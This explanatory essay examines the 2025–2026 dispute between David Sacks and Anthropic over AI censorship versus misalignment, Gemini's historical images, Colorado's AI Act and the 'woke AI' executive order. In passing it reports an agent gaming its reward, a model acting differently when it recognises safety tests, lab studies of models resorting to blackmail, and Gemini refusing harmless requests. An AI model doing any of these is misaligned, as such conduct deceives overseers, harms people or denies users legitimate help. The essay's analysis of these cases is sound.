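# Is state-driven AI censorship a greater danger than misaligned AI?

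## The two claims and the October 2025 dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks and Anthropic argued publicly about whether state-driven AI censorship is a greater danger than misaligned AI. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until spring 2026, says the worst danger is that government could use AI to distort information, watch people and control them. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, and its co-founder Jack Clark are chiefly concerned with AI systems that pursue goals nobody meant them to have, and with people who use powerful systems to do harm.

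Most of the argument concerns large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, for example to build weapons or seize power. State-driven AI censorship means a government uses law, contracts or threats to change what AI systems will say.

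A technique that makes models follow their developers' wishes more reliably reduces the risk of misalignment, which is a failure of control. The same technique would also be useful to a censor, because censorship depends on reliable control.

"Greater danger" is ambiguous too. It could mean a danger that is more likely, comes sooner, does more harm if it comes, or is harder to reverse. A slant in chatbot answers could be quite likely and still end with the next election or product release. A misaligned system that killed many people might be much less likely, but nobody could undo the deaths. Sacks and Anthropic can each be right by their own measure. Sacks argues mostly from likelihood, since he thinks the thing he fears has already begun, while Anthropic argues mostly from severity and permanence.

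### Sacks's argument

Sacks made his case at length in a podcast interview, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted on 3 November. His argument, transcribed in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), has four steps.

1. People in power press AI developers to favour certain views. Sacks's examples were state laws against algorithmic discrimination, Colorado's among them, and an executive order by President Biden that he said had about 20 pages on DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion, meaning policies to raise the representation and treatment of disadvantaged groups).
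2. Developers build the preference into their models. A company that fears liability adds a "DEI layer" that withholds or alters answers, and Sacks blamed such a layer for the historical images that Google's Gemini got wrong.
3. AI becomes the main way people get information online, so whoever shapes the models shapes what people believe.
4. The same systems become personal assistants that know their users' affairs, which makes them a "perfect tool for the government to monitor and control you".

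He called the result "Orwellian AI" and the biggest risk of the technology, closer to George Orwell's *1984* than to the *Terminator* films.

The link between official pressure and bias needs the most evidence, because a company may slant its model for its own reasons. Surveillance does not require a biased model. An assistant that gave perfectly accurate answers would still hold a record of its user's life, so Sacks could be right about monitoring even if he is wrong about DEI.

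His remedies all aim to keep power over AI dispersed. He wanted one federal standard to replace 50 sets of state rules, though he expected a fight over how strict it would be. He wanted more American open-source models, which people can run on their own hardware to keep control of their own information. He also wanted rival companies to keep competing. He counted five major ones, with none pulling ahead of the others, and admitted he did not know what to do if the market shrank to one or two. Open models would at least leave an alternative in that case. The federal standard fits the aim of dispersing power less well, because it would stop a state like Colorado from pressuring developers but would also leave a single set of rules for whoever next governs in Washington.

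Sacks credited the idea to one of his interviewers, the investor Marc Andreessen. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen treated "AI alignment" as largely a new name for policing speech on social media. He discussed the essay in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. Vice President J.D. Vance brought the theme into government policy in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship.

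After Sacks left office, he was warning about Trump's government. In May 2026 he and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, lobbied the president against an executive order that would have created a government testing regime for advanced models (Kahn, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, 2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June instead set up a voluntary framework under which companies share certain models with the government before wider release, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, welcomed the order and said in a post that cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 let companies comply without delaying their models (MLex, *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*, 2026).

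Three days later Sacks attacked public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the AI companies, and Trump was considering a "partnership" of his own. Sacks warned of a "central government AI" that would "curate reality", as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. He said it could rewrite history, watch Americans en masse and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. This argument needs fewer steps than his November 2025 one, because an owner can order a change in a model directly. The earlier argument had to show that a liability law led a nervous company to add a layer. But Sacks was responding to proposals, so his argument offers little evidence of how likely the danger is.

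### Clark's argument

The essay that set off the dispute, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), began as a talk at a conference in Berkeley, California, and was published on 13 October. Clark compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark wrote, we turn on the light and find real creatures.

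The argument behind the imagery is that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They set up the right conditions, and the system that develops is too complex for anyone to have planned, so they cannot fully explain or predict how it will behave.

Clark's example was an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, in this case the game's score. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described it in a post they published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The agent steered the boat to the middle of the course, drove through a high-score barrel, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came round to hit the barrel again. It did this indefinitely and never finished the race, because its developers had rewarded points when they wanted it to race. Clark saw no difference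 in kind between that agent and a language model whose training rewards something that merely correlates with being helpful.

Clark next raised "situational awareness", meaning signs in a model's output that it registers what it is and what situation it is in. Anthropic's own report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, showed a jump in such signs. Clark said his argument did not depend on whether the model was really self-aware. The practical problem is that a good result in a safety test is worth less if the model can tell it is being tested. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of the company's pre-release safety tests as tests. When researchers altered the internals of a test model so that it no longer registered a test as a test, it behaved worse.

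Clark's last reason for fear was that AI had started to help build its successors. He said the industry had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency", but not self-improving AI. In the 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from the point where one generation builds the next on its own.

Clark's requests were modest by comparison. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to mental health and to children, and publish what they know about misalignment. He expected a crisis and wanted companies to be in the habit of disclosing information before it came.

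In the November interview, Sacks answered that "the AI does not come up with its own objective" and that people have to prompt it, check what it produces and prompt again. But nobody claimed that the boat agent had invented its goal. People gave it one that differed from what they had in mind. The disagreement is therefore about whether such mismatches stay small, visible and easy to fix as systems become more capable. The boat example doesn't settle this, since the agent did no damage and anyone watching could see what had gone wrong. Sacks's point about human checking is relevant, but checking becomes less reliable as people hand over longer tasks and look only at the result.

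He also dismissed as "contrived" the laboratory studies in which models resort to blackmail, arguing that researchers can easily steer a model towards the answer they want. Amodei replied to that kind of criticism in 2026, writing that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards. He added that one of Anthropic's worrying results came from real production training environments.

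### The exchange, and the laws behind it

The dispute was as much about state law as about AI itself. Earlier in 2025, Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed and the Senate rejected 99 to 1. At the end of September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish safety protocols for their most advanced models and protects whistleblowers. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly.

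On 14 October, the day after Clark's essay appeared, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Regulatory capture means an industry or company shaping regulation to serve itself, for example by burdening smaller rivals. Pietsch (2025) reported the post in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

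Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared the law's requirements to labels on food and medicine.

Six days after Sacks's post, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to the Democratic Party, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that the real issue was the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". "Woke AI" is critics' name for AI whose answers lean towards progressive views, especially on race and sex. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, sided with Sacks, writing "Indeed".

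The "backdoor" charge conflates two kinds of law. A law against algorithmic discrimination covers the results an automated system produces for different groups, and arguably pushes developers to adjust answers. SB 53 is about what companies disclose about safety, and has no rule on what a model may say about race, sex or history. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made a better complaint when he accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so its rules do reach well beyond the state.

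Anthropic formally answered on 21 October. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the company had long preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He said Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. He also listed its government contracts and denied that its models were unusually biased. Sacks denied that he was singling the company out. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and said Anthropic itself had chosen to look like "a foe of the Trump administration".

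### What the capture charge can show

The charge of regulatory capture is weak based on the text of SB 53. Regulatory capture classically burdens smaller rivals, but this law exempts them and applies to Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was then $7 billion.

Sacks's fuller accusation concerned what might follow SB 53. In the November interview, he said that a lawyer who had heard Clark's talk reported an admission from the question session that disclosure was a "stepping stone" to a system in which Washington approves each model before release, and that frightening people was part of the plan. Sacks called this a smoking gun. The report is second-hand, and Clark asks only for disclosure in his published text. Still, Anthropic openly says it would accept stricter rules later. In the 2026 essay, Amodei proposed starting with transparency and tightening the law if strong evidence of danger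 emerged. Sacks thinks the company means to pursue stricter rules regardless of the evidence, while Amodei makes each step depend on it.

Even if Sacks is entirely right about the motives, little follows about misalignment. A company can exaggerate a real danger for profit, just as a lock maker can profit from real burglaries. Proof of regulatory capture would be a good reason to discount Anthropic's word and ask for evidence that does not depend on it, but it would not change the evidence from the boat and the test results.

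One of Sacks's interviewers tried to go further by asking why Anthropic was buying computer chips faster than anybody if it really believed in a monster. The purchases would be strong evidence of insincerity if abstaining could stop the monster. Amodei holds that it could not, because other companies would build the same systems nearly as fast. His view may be self-serving, but it means one would expect heavy spending from a sincere Anthropic as well as from a cynical one.

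Every side's motives can be questioned. By December 2025 Anthropic was the world's fourth-most valuable private company, as its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Talk of immense and dangerous power can make its product look more valuable, and rules modelled on its existing practice would require it to change little. Hoffman's venture firm had invested in Anthropic. Sacks came to government from venture capital, whose start-ups gain from light regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz, which hosted him in November, was investing in new model companies. 404 Media granted that many critics of the industry would find Clark's warnings self-serving, but said the accusation would be more persuasive if it did not come from Sacks and Musk, who it said had found a better way to bend regulation towards their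 own investments by working for the president.

Sacks has continued to question the motives of people who warn about AI. In September 2026 he said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that a researcher's much-discussed resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

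### How Anthropic ranks the dangers

The October exchange makes the two sides look further apart than they are. Amodei's 2026 essay sorts the risks of powerful AI into five classes: AI systems that act on harmful goals of their own, individuals or small groups using AI for mass destruction, large actors using it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of very fast change. He does not strictly rank all five, but he writes that people should worry about the seizure of power "likely substantially more" than about destruction by small groups, even though he thinks an AI-assisted biological attack could kill millions.

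He is more moderate about misalignment than his critics suggest. He calls it a real risk that has a measurable probability and is not trivial to address, but he rejects the view that it is inevitable, or even that one can show from first principles that it is probable.

Amodei's account of AI in the hands of a government overlaps heavily with Sacks's. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI would remove that limit. A government could read and make sense of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it. It could also give each citizen an AI companion that shapes their opinions over years. Like Sacks, Amodei cites *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, followed by democracies that compete in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He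 calls mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda in democracies entirely illegitimate. In 2026, Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons led to a conflict with the Pentagon, which Platformer covered.

Amodei also gives a reason to think the harm from state control of AI could last, which Sacks's case needs. The harm from a biased chatbot can be reversed as long as people can change their government or their software, but it becomes very hard to reverse once the government can use AI to find and break up opposition before it forms. State control of AI ranks as the greater danger on severity and permanence, as well as likelihood, only if it includes this power to suppress opposition. That requires systems far more powerful than the chatbots that upset Sacks in 2025, and someone who expects such systems has reason to worry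 about misalignment too.

The remaining disagreement is largely about which rules increase the danger. Sacks says that regulation promoted through fear gives government the power people should be afraid of. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead towards an autocratic surveillance state. He also wants new limits on government, through civil liberties laws or perhaps a constitutional amendment. SB 53 gives California information about safety but no veto over a model's release. A licensing office in Washington would be different, because an official who can delay a release for months has the leverage to ask for changes to the model's answers.

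## Did government pressure produce biased AI? Google Gemini and the Colorado AI Act

Sacks's warning depends on the causal claim that officials who want to prevent discrimination push developers into building biased models. His two main examples are the historical images that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024 and the Colorado AI Act, which the state adopted that May. The Gemini images were plainly wrong, but the public evidence points to Google's own choices as the cause. Colorado did put legal pressure on developers, but its law never took effect.

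### The Gemini images

Google let its Gemini chatbot create images of people from the start of February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that many complained that Gemini apparently refused to show white people at all. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. Google paused the feature on 22 February.

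Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president then responsible for Google Search, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google's users live all over the world, he wrote, so the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. He added that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

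Raghavan did not spell out the mechanism, but an instruction to vary the people shown could produce historically false images. An image generator learns from existing pictures, so if most of its pictures of doctors show white men, a request for "a doctor" will usually produce a white man. A developer can correct for this by adding a hidden instruction to vary ethnicity and sex, which works for the doctor because the user left those details open. A request for a German soldier in 1943 largely determines them, so the hidden instruction conflicts with the request. Unless the system distinguishes between these two kinds of request, it will apply the same correction to both.

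This makes Gemini a small case of misalignment. Google wanted its pictures to show a variety of people where that was plausible, but it specified something cruder and got pictures it did not want. Clark's boat-racing agent failed in much the same way. Google still made a value judgement about whom its pictures should show, and critics can fairly object to it. But a censor would have wanted the false pictures, and Google withdrew them within a month.

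### What the Biden administration asked for

Sacks blamed official pressure, including the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, about three months before the Gemini feature appeared. The order required companies training the very largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but it had no rule about what an image generator should show. Its section on equity and civil rights directed federal agencies to write guidance on tenant screening, hiring by federal contractors and the use of AI in public benefits, among other things. That section takes up only a few of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, although bias comes up elsewhere too.

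Officials can also use threats or requests to press a company to change speech without a legal requirement, which is known as jawboning. The closest thing on the public record is the voluntary commitments that Google and six other companies made to the White House in July 2023, which included prioritising research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. The commitments gave companies some encouragement to work on bias, but the industry was already doing so. In July 2022, 15 months before Biden signed his order, OpenAI announced that it had changed its image generator DALL-E 2 to show more varied people when a request did not specify race or sex.

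The House Judiciary Committee has looked for stronger evidence. In December 2024 its Republican staff published a report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing AI output, going back to January 2020. These requests do not themselves show that the administration pressured the companies.

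In September 2025, Alphabet's lawyers admitted to the committee in writing that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company over COVID-19 videos on YouTube that did not break its rules. This shows that the administration was willing to pressure Google, which makes pressure over Gemini more plausible. But the admission concerned videos that users had uploaded, and it is not evidence that anyone in government asked for the tuning behind Gemini's images.

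Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has also declined to blame the government for Gemini's pictures of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against Colorado, cites them as an example of "editorial choices made by AI developers". xAI was accusing Colorado of bending AI towards progressive views, so it had good reason to mention any official pressure on Google that it knew of.

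xAI cited China as an example of a government shaping models. Developers there remove problematic material from training data and keep databases of sensitive keywords. The Chinese model DeepSeek either refuses questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre or gives answers the government endorses, and it recites the official position on Taiwan. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese example includes a legal duty, a known method and answers that match the official line, all of which are missing from the case against the Biden administration over Gemini.

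### Why chatbots lean left

Gemini was one faulty product, but Sacks could reply that chatbots in general lean left, and there is good evidence that Americans see them that way. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Google's models had the lowest perceived slant of any company's, a year after the Gemini images.

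The study measured how answers looked to readers, not whether they were accurate, and a correct answer can seem slanted to someone who disagrees with it. But its design avoids a weakness of earlier work, much of which gave models political questionnaires. Paul Röttger and colleagues tested that method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using the Political Compass Test, a popular set of 62 statements. They found that models gave substantively different answers when they could reply freely instead of picking an option, and that rewording the prompt also changed the results. People seldom ask a chatbot to tick "strongly agree", so a questionnaire score may reveal little about what users read.

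The best clue about causes comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a 2023 paper by Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues. They put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only to predict text tended to resemble people with lower incomes and moderate views. Models that developers then trained on human ratings moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. So the training text carries opinions of its own, and the rating stage can shift them. Röttger's objection applies here too, because the study relied on multiple-choice questions. But the study appeared seven months before Biden's order, so the order cannot have caused the leaning it measured.

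xAI explains in its complaint that developers give the people who rank a model's answers written guidance on what counts as a good answer. One developer may reward blunt answers on political topics, and another may penalise anything that sounds insensitive. Training on these rankings then builds the raters' preferences into the model.

A chatbot's reasoning error can be mistaken for political bias. xAI cites a blogger who told four chatbots that a gas station was 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive there to get gas for the car. Grok answered "Drive" and the other three answered "Walk", which xAI took as a sign of "eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that the other three didn't account for the car having to be at the pump.

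### What Colorado's law required

The Colorado AI Act is a better example for Sacks because the state did impose a duty on developers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people worse, or produces worse results for them, because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The definition included disparate impact, where a tool produces worse results for one group even if nobody intended it, but it covered only treatment or impact that was "unlawful".

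The duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially contribute to decisions with a significant effect on someone's education, employment, borrowing, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or access to essential government services. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Developers had to document their training data and bias tests, and tell the state attorney general within 90 days of learning that their system had probably discriminated. Businesses had to assess the system's impact and notify the people it affected. A company that followed the required steps was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. Each violation carried a penalty of $20,000.

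According to MeriTalk, Sacks said on the All-In podcast in autumn 2025 that the only way he saw for developers to comply was to build "a new DEI layer into the models" to prevent outputs that might have a disparate impact. He called this the whole point of the law.

A hiring tool shows what the duty would have involved. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the tool passes 50 from the first group and 30 from the second. The second group's pass rate is 60% of the first group's. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted for employers in 1978, a figure below four-fifths, or 80%, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass 40 people from the second group to reach 80%. Colorado did not adopt this threshold or any other number. Even under the federal guideline, a low ratio only starts an inquiry, and an employer can defend the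 tool by showing that it measures something the job requires.

The company's next step should depend on why the ratio is low. If the tool marks people down for employment gaps that have no bearing on the work, removing that criterion would make the tool fairer and probably more accurate, without a DEI layer. If the tool instead measures a skill the job needs, and fewer applicants in the second group have it, a company that feared a lawsuit might raise that group's scores anyway, which is the outcome Sacks predicts. Congress had already banned the crudest version of this in 1991, when it prohibited adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. So Sacks identified a real temptation, but he was wrong that a developer had no other way to comply.

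The law applied less directly to a chatbot's answers about history than to hiring tools. Gemini's answer to a question about the Vikings does not decide whether anyone gets a job, a loan or a home. The Colorado General Assembly also exempted question-answering systems unless they contributed substantially to one of the listed decisions. The law came closest to regulating what a chatbot says by requiring exempt systems to have a use policy that prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. The bill did not define "harmful", and a nervous developer could have satisfied the requirement by making its chatbot refuse more questions.

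The Colorado AI Act could have influenced what chatbots say, but only indirectly and in ways that developers could largely avoid. xAI argued that Grok itself was a high-risk system because personnel departments can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. Grok also answers questions about history, so retraining it to produce different hiring results might change its other answers. But the developer's duty covered only a system's "intended and contracted uses". A company could limit its adjustments to a hiring product, or refuse to sell the model for hiring.

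### The lawsuit and the repeal

Colorado's own leaders doubted the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have enforced it, said in August 2025 that it was "really problematic". The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. Its complaint relies chiefly on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. xAI argues that a developer makes editorial choices whenever it selects training data, writes guidance for raters or drafts the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. A model's output is therefore the developer's speech. By penalising some differences in treatment while exempting efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", the company says, Colorado took a side in a political dispute and forced Grok to take it too.

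This argument is much stronger for an essay about racial justice than for a ranked list of job applicants. Employers also use words when they reject people, but that has never exempted hiring from discrimination law. The argument would also protect a developer that wanted a progressive chatbot as much as it protects xAI.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with a different argument, based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department claimed that fear of liability for unequal results would compel companies to discriminate by race or sex, and that the diversity exemption would authorise them to do so. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the department's civil rights division, said in a statement (Justice Department, 2026) that states cannot legally make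 developers "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

The compulsion argument is about companies that raise scores out of fear, and it has some force for the reasons given above. The other argument depends on a broad reading of the exemption, which covered using AI for the sole purpose of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants. In the hiring example, the exemption would protect an effort to get more people from the second group to apply, but it would not clearly protect passing 40 of them instead of 30. Still, it might have covered a system that treated people differently by using race to decide who saw a job advertisement.

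No judge has ruled on any of this. On 27 April the court granted both sides' request to pause the case. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, barred Weiser from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's forthcoming motion for a preliminary injunction.

On 14 May Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Businesses must instead tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review. The law excludes language systems that only provide information, so it now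 clearly does not cover a chatbot's account of the Vikings.

The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the original act was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The lawsuit remains open. xAI must file its motion within 28 days of the state's final rules, which were still an interim draft in late October (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no such motion on the docket in mid-November. The privacy group EPIC points out that the repeal could make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

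The Colorado AI Act never took effect, so it could have changed models only if developers prepared for it. Sacks's claim about the law was a prediction, which can't be tested now that the law has been repealed.

### The federal reversal and the harm it leaves out

Federal policy had reversed in the meantime. Biden's order treated algorithmic discrimination as a danger the government should prevent. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three months later he told agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact cases. That July, he cited the Gemini images in an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

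On 11 December 2025 Trump signed another order, against state AI laws, that criticised Colorado's by name. He wrote that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and he called on Congress to pass a light national standard. The department joined xAI's case four months later. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's act in July 2026, even after its repeal.

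"False results" is a poor description of what a hiring tool might produce. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier is false because historians know who fought for Germany. A hiring score, by contrast, predicts how well someone will do a job. The employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done, and the original score may be the mistaken one.

Scholars of fairness in AI have long complained that arguments about speech and future catastrophe draw attention away from this kind of harm. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues insisted, in reply to an open letter about the risks of advanced AI, that the harms of automated systems are "real and present". The criticism applies to both sides. Sacks discusses discrimination law as a source of censorship and says little about the applicants it protects, and none of Amodei's five classes of risk is about biased decisions on jobs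 or loans.

Experiments suggest that such bias is real, though its direction varies. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington changed only the names on more than 500 résumés and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the opposite when they gave chatbots realistic details about the employer. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

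The second result is the kind of bias Sacks objects to. Colorado's original law would have covered it, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination protected people of every race and both sexes. The new law relies more on the person who is turned down to challenge the decision. She can ask for an explanation and a human review, but she cannot tell from her own rejection that the tool passed 50 people from one group and 30 from the other.

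## The federal order against "woke AI" and the charge that it is itself state pressure

Colorado's law never took effect, but a federal attempt to influence AI models did. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which restricts federal agencies to buying language models that meet two conditions, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Supporters see the order as a customer declining to pay for a biased product, while critics see officials using public money to change what AI systems say, as Sacks warns. The order is fairly mild on paper. The same administration treated Anthropic much more harshly in 2026, in a dispute about what Claude would do for the military.

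### The text of the order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) opens with three examples of bias and names no company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, which matches the Gemini images. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The pictures of popes and Vikings contained factual errors, and the refusal was unequal treatment. The nuclear answer was a moral judgement that most people would find absurd, but nobody can check it against a historical record.

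The two conditions, which the order calls the Unbiased AI Principles, are as follows:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

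Trump's broad definition of DEI covers suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating on either basis, which people of any politics might oppose. It also covers "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars study and dispute these ideas, and a model could hardly discuss American history without mentioning some of them. Sacks said on X that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he told them to call Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who campaigns against DEI.

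The order applies only to federal purchasing. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how models sold on the private market work. But if an agency ends a contract because a model violated the order's principles, and the vendor had a reasonable time to fix it, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service. That cost could be large and hard to predict if the agency has built the model into its software.

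### The budget office's memo

The president left the details to the Office of Management and Budget. Its director set them out on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04 (Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

An agency that wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about benefits, for example, must ask the vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (usually called a model card or system card), user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Large developers already publish most of this.

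The agency may then ask for more, and a footnote suggests that it might do so for chatbots that serve the public. It can request the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which outputs the developer's filters block, and how the model performed in tests for bias. If asked, a developer would also have to disclose any change it made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one, such as Colorado's or China's.

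The agency then writes the requirements into the contract as conditions of eligibility and payment. If the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report answers that violate the requirements. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest.

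National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires two years after its date unless the budget office extends it.

Vought's memo set no pass mark and listed no forbidden answers. It also quoted the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use, circulated a draft clause for AI purchases. The Financial Times reported that the draft included the neutrality principle, again with DEI as its example, and would also have required vendors to permit any lawful government use of their models. There is little other public evidence of how agencies have applied the memo. It covers the wording of contracts, with little on how officials judge a model's answers.

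### The civil-liberties objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the campaign against "woke AI" a civil liberties nightmare in August 2025. Critics of the order mainly complain that officials decide what counts as neutral, that DEI is the only dogma it names, and that companies will change the models everyone uses in order to keep federal contracts.

Defenders of the order usually answer the complaint about officials by saying that every buyer sets specifications and that a vendor can satisfy the neutrality rule through disclosure. The order's text supports this, because Trump directed the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. Read literally, the neutrality rule would even allow an openly progressive chatbot, as long as users could readily see the judgements built into it and its factual answers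 were true.

Disclosure offers vendors less protection in practice, because an official who dislikes what a vendor discloses can buy from a competitor without giving that as the reason. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a vendor could not sue an agency for misreading the principles, though it might have a claim under its contract or the Constitution. A model might explain a wage gap by summarising the research for and against systemic racism as a cause. Truth-seeking requires this, but a hostile official could still report the answer for incorporating a DEI concept.

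The complaint about the order's treatment of DEI is correct. A model that slanted its answers towards conservative views would also break the neutrality rule, but none of the order's examples describes such a model. Vendors can infer from the examples which kind of bias is likely to get them into trouble.

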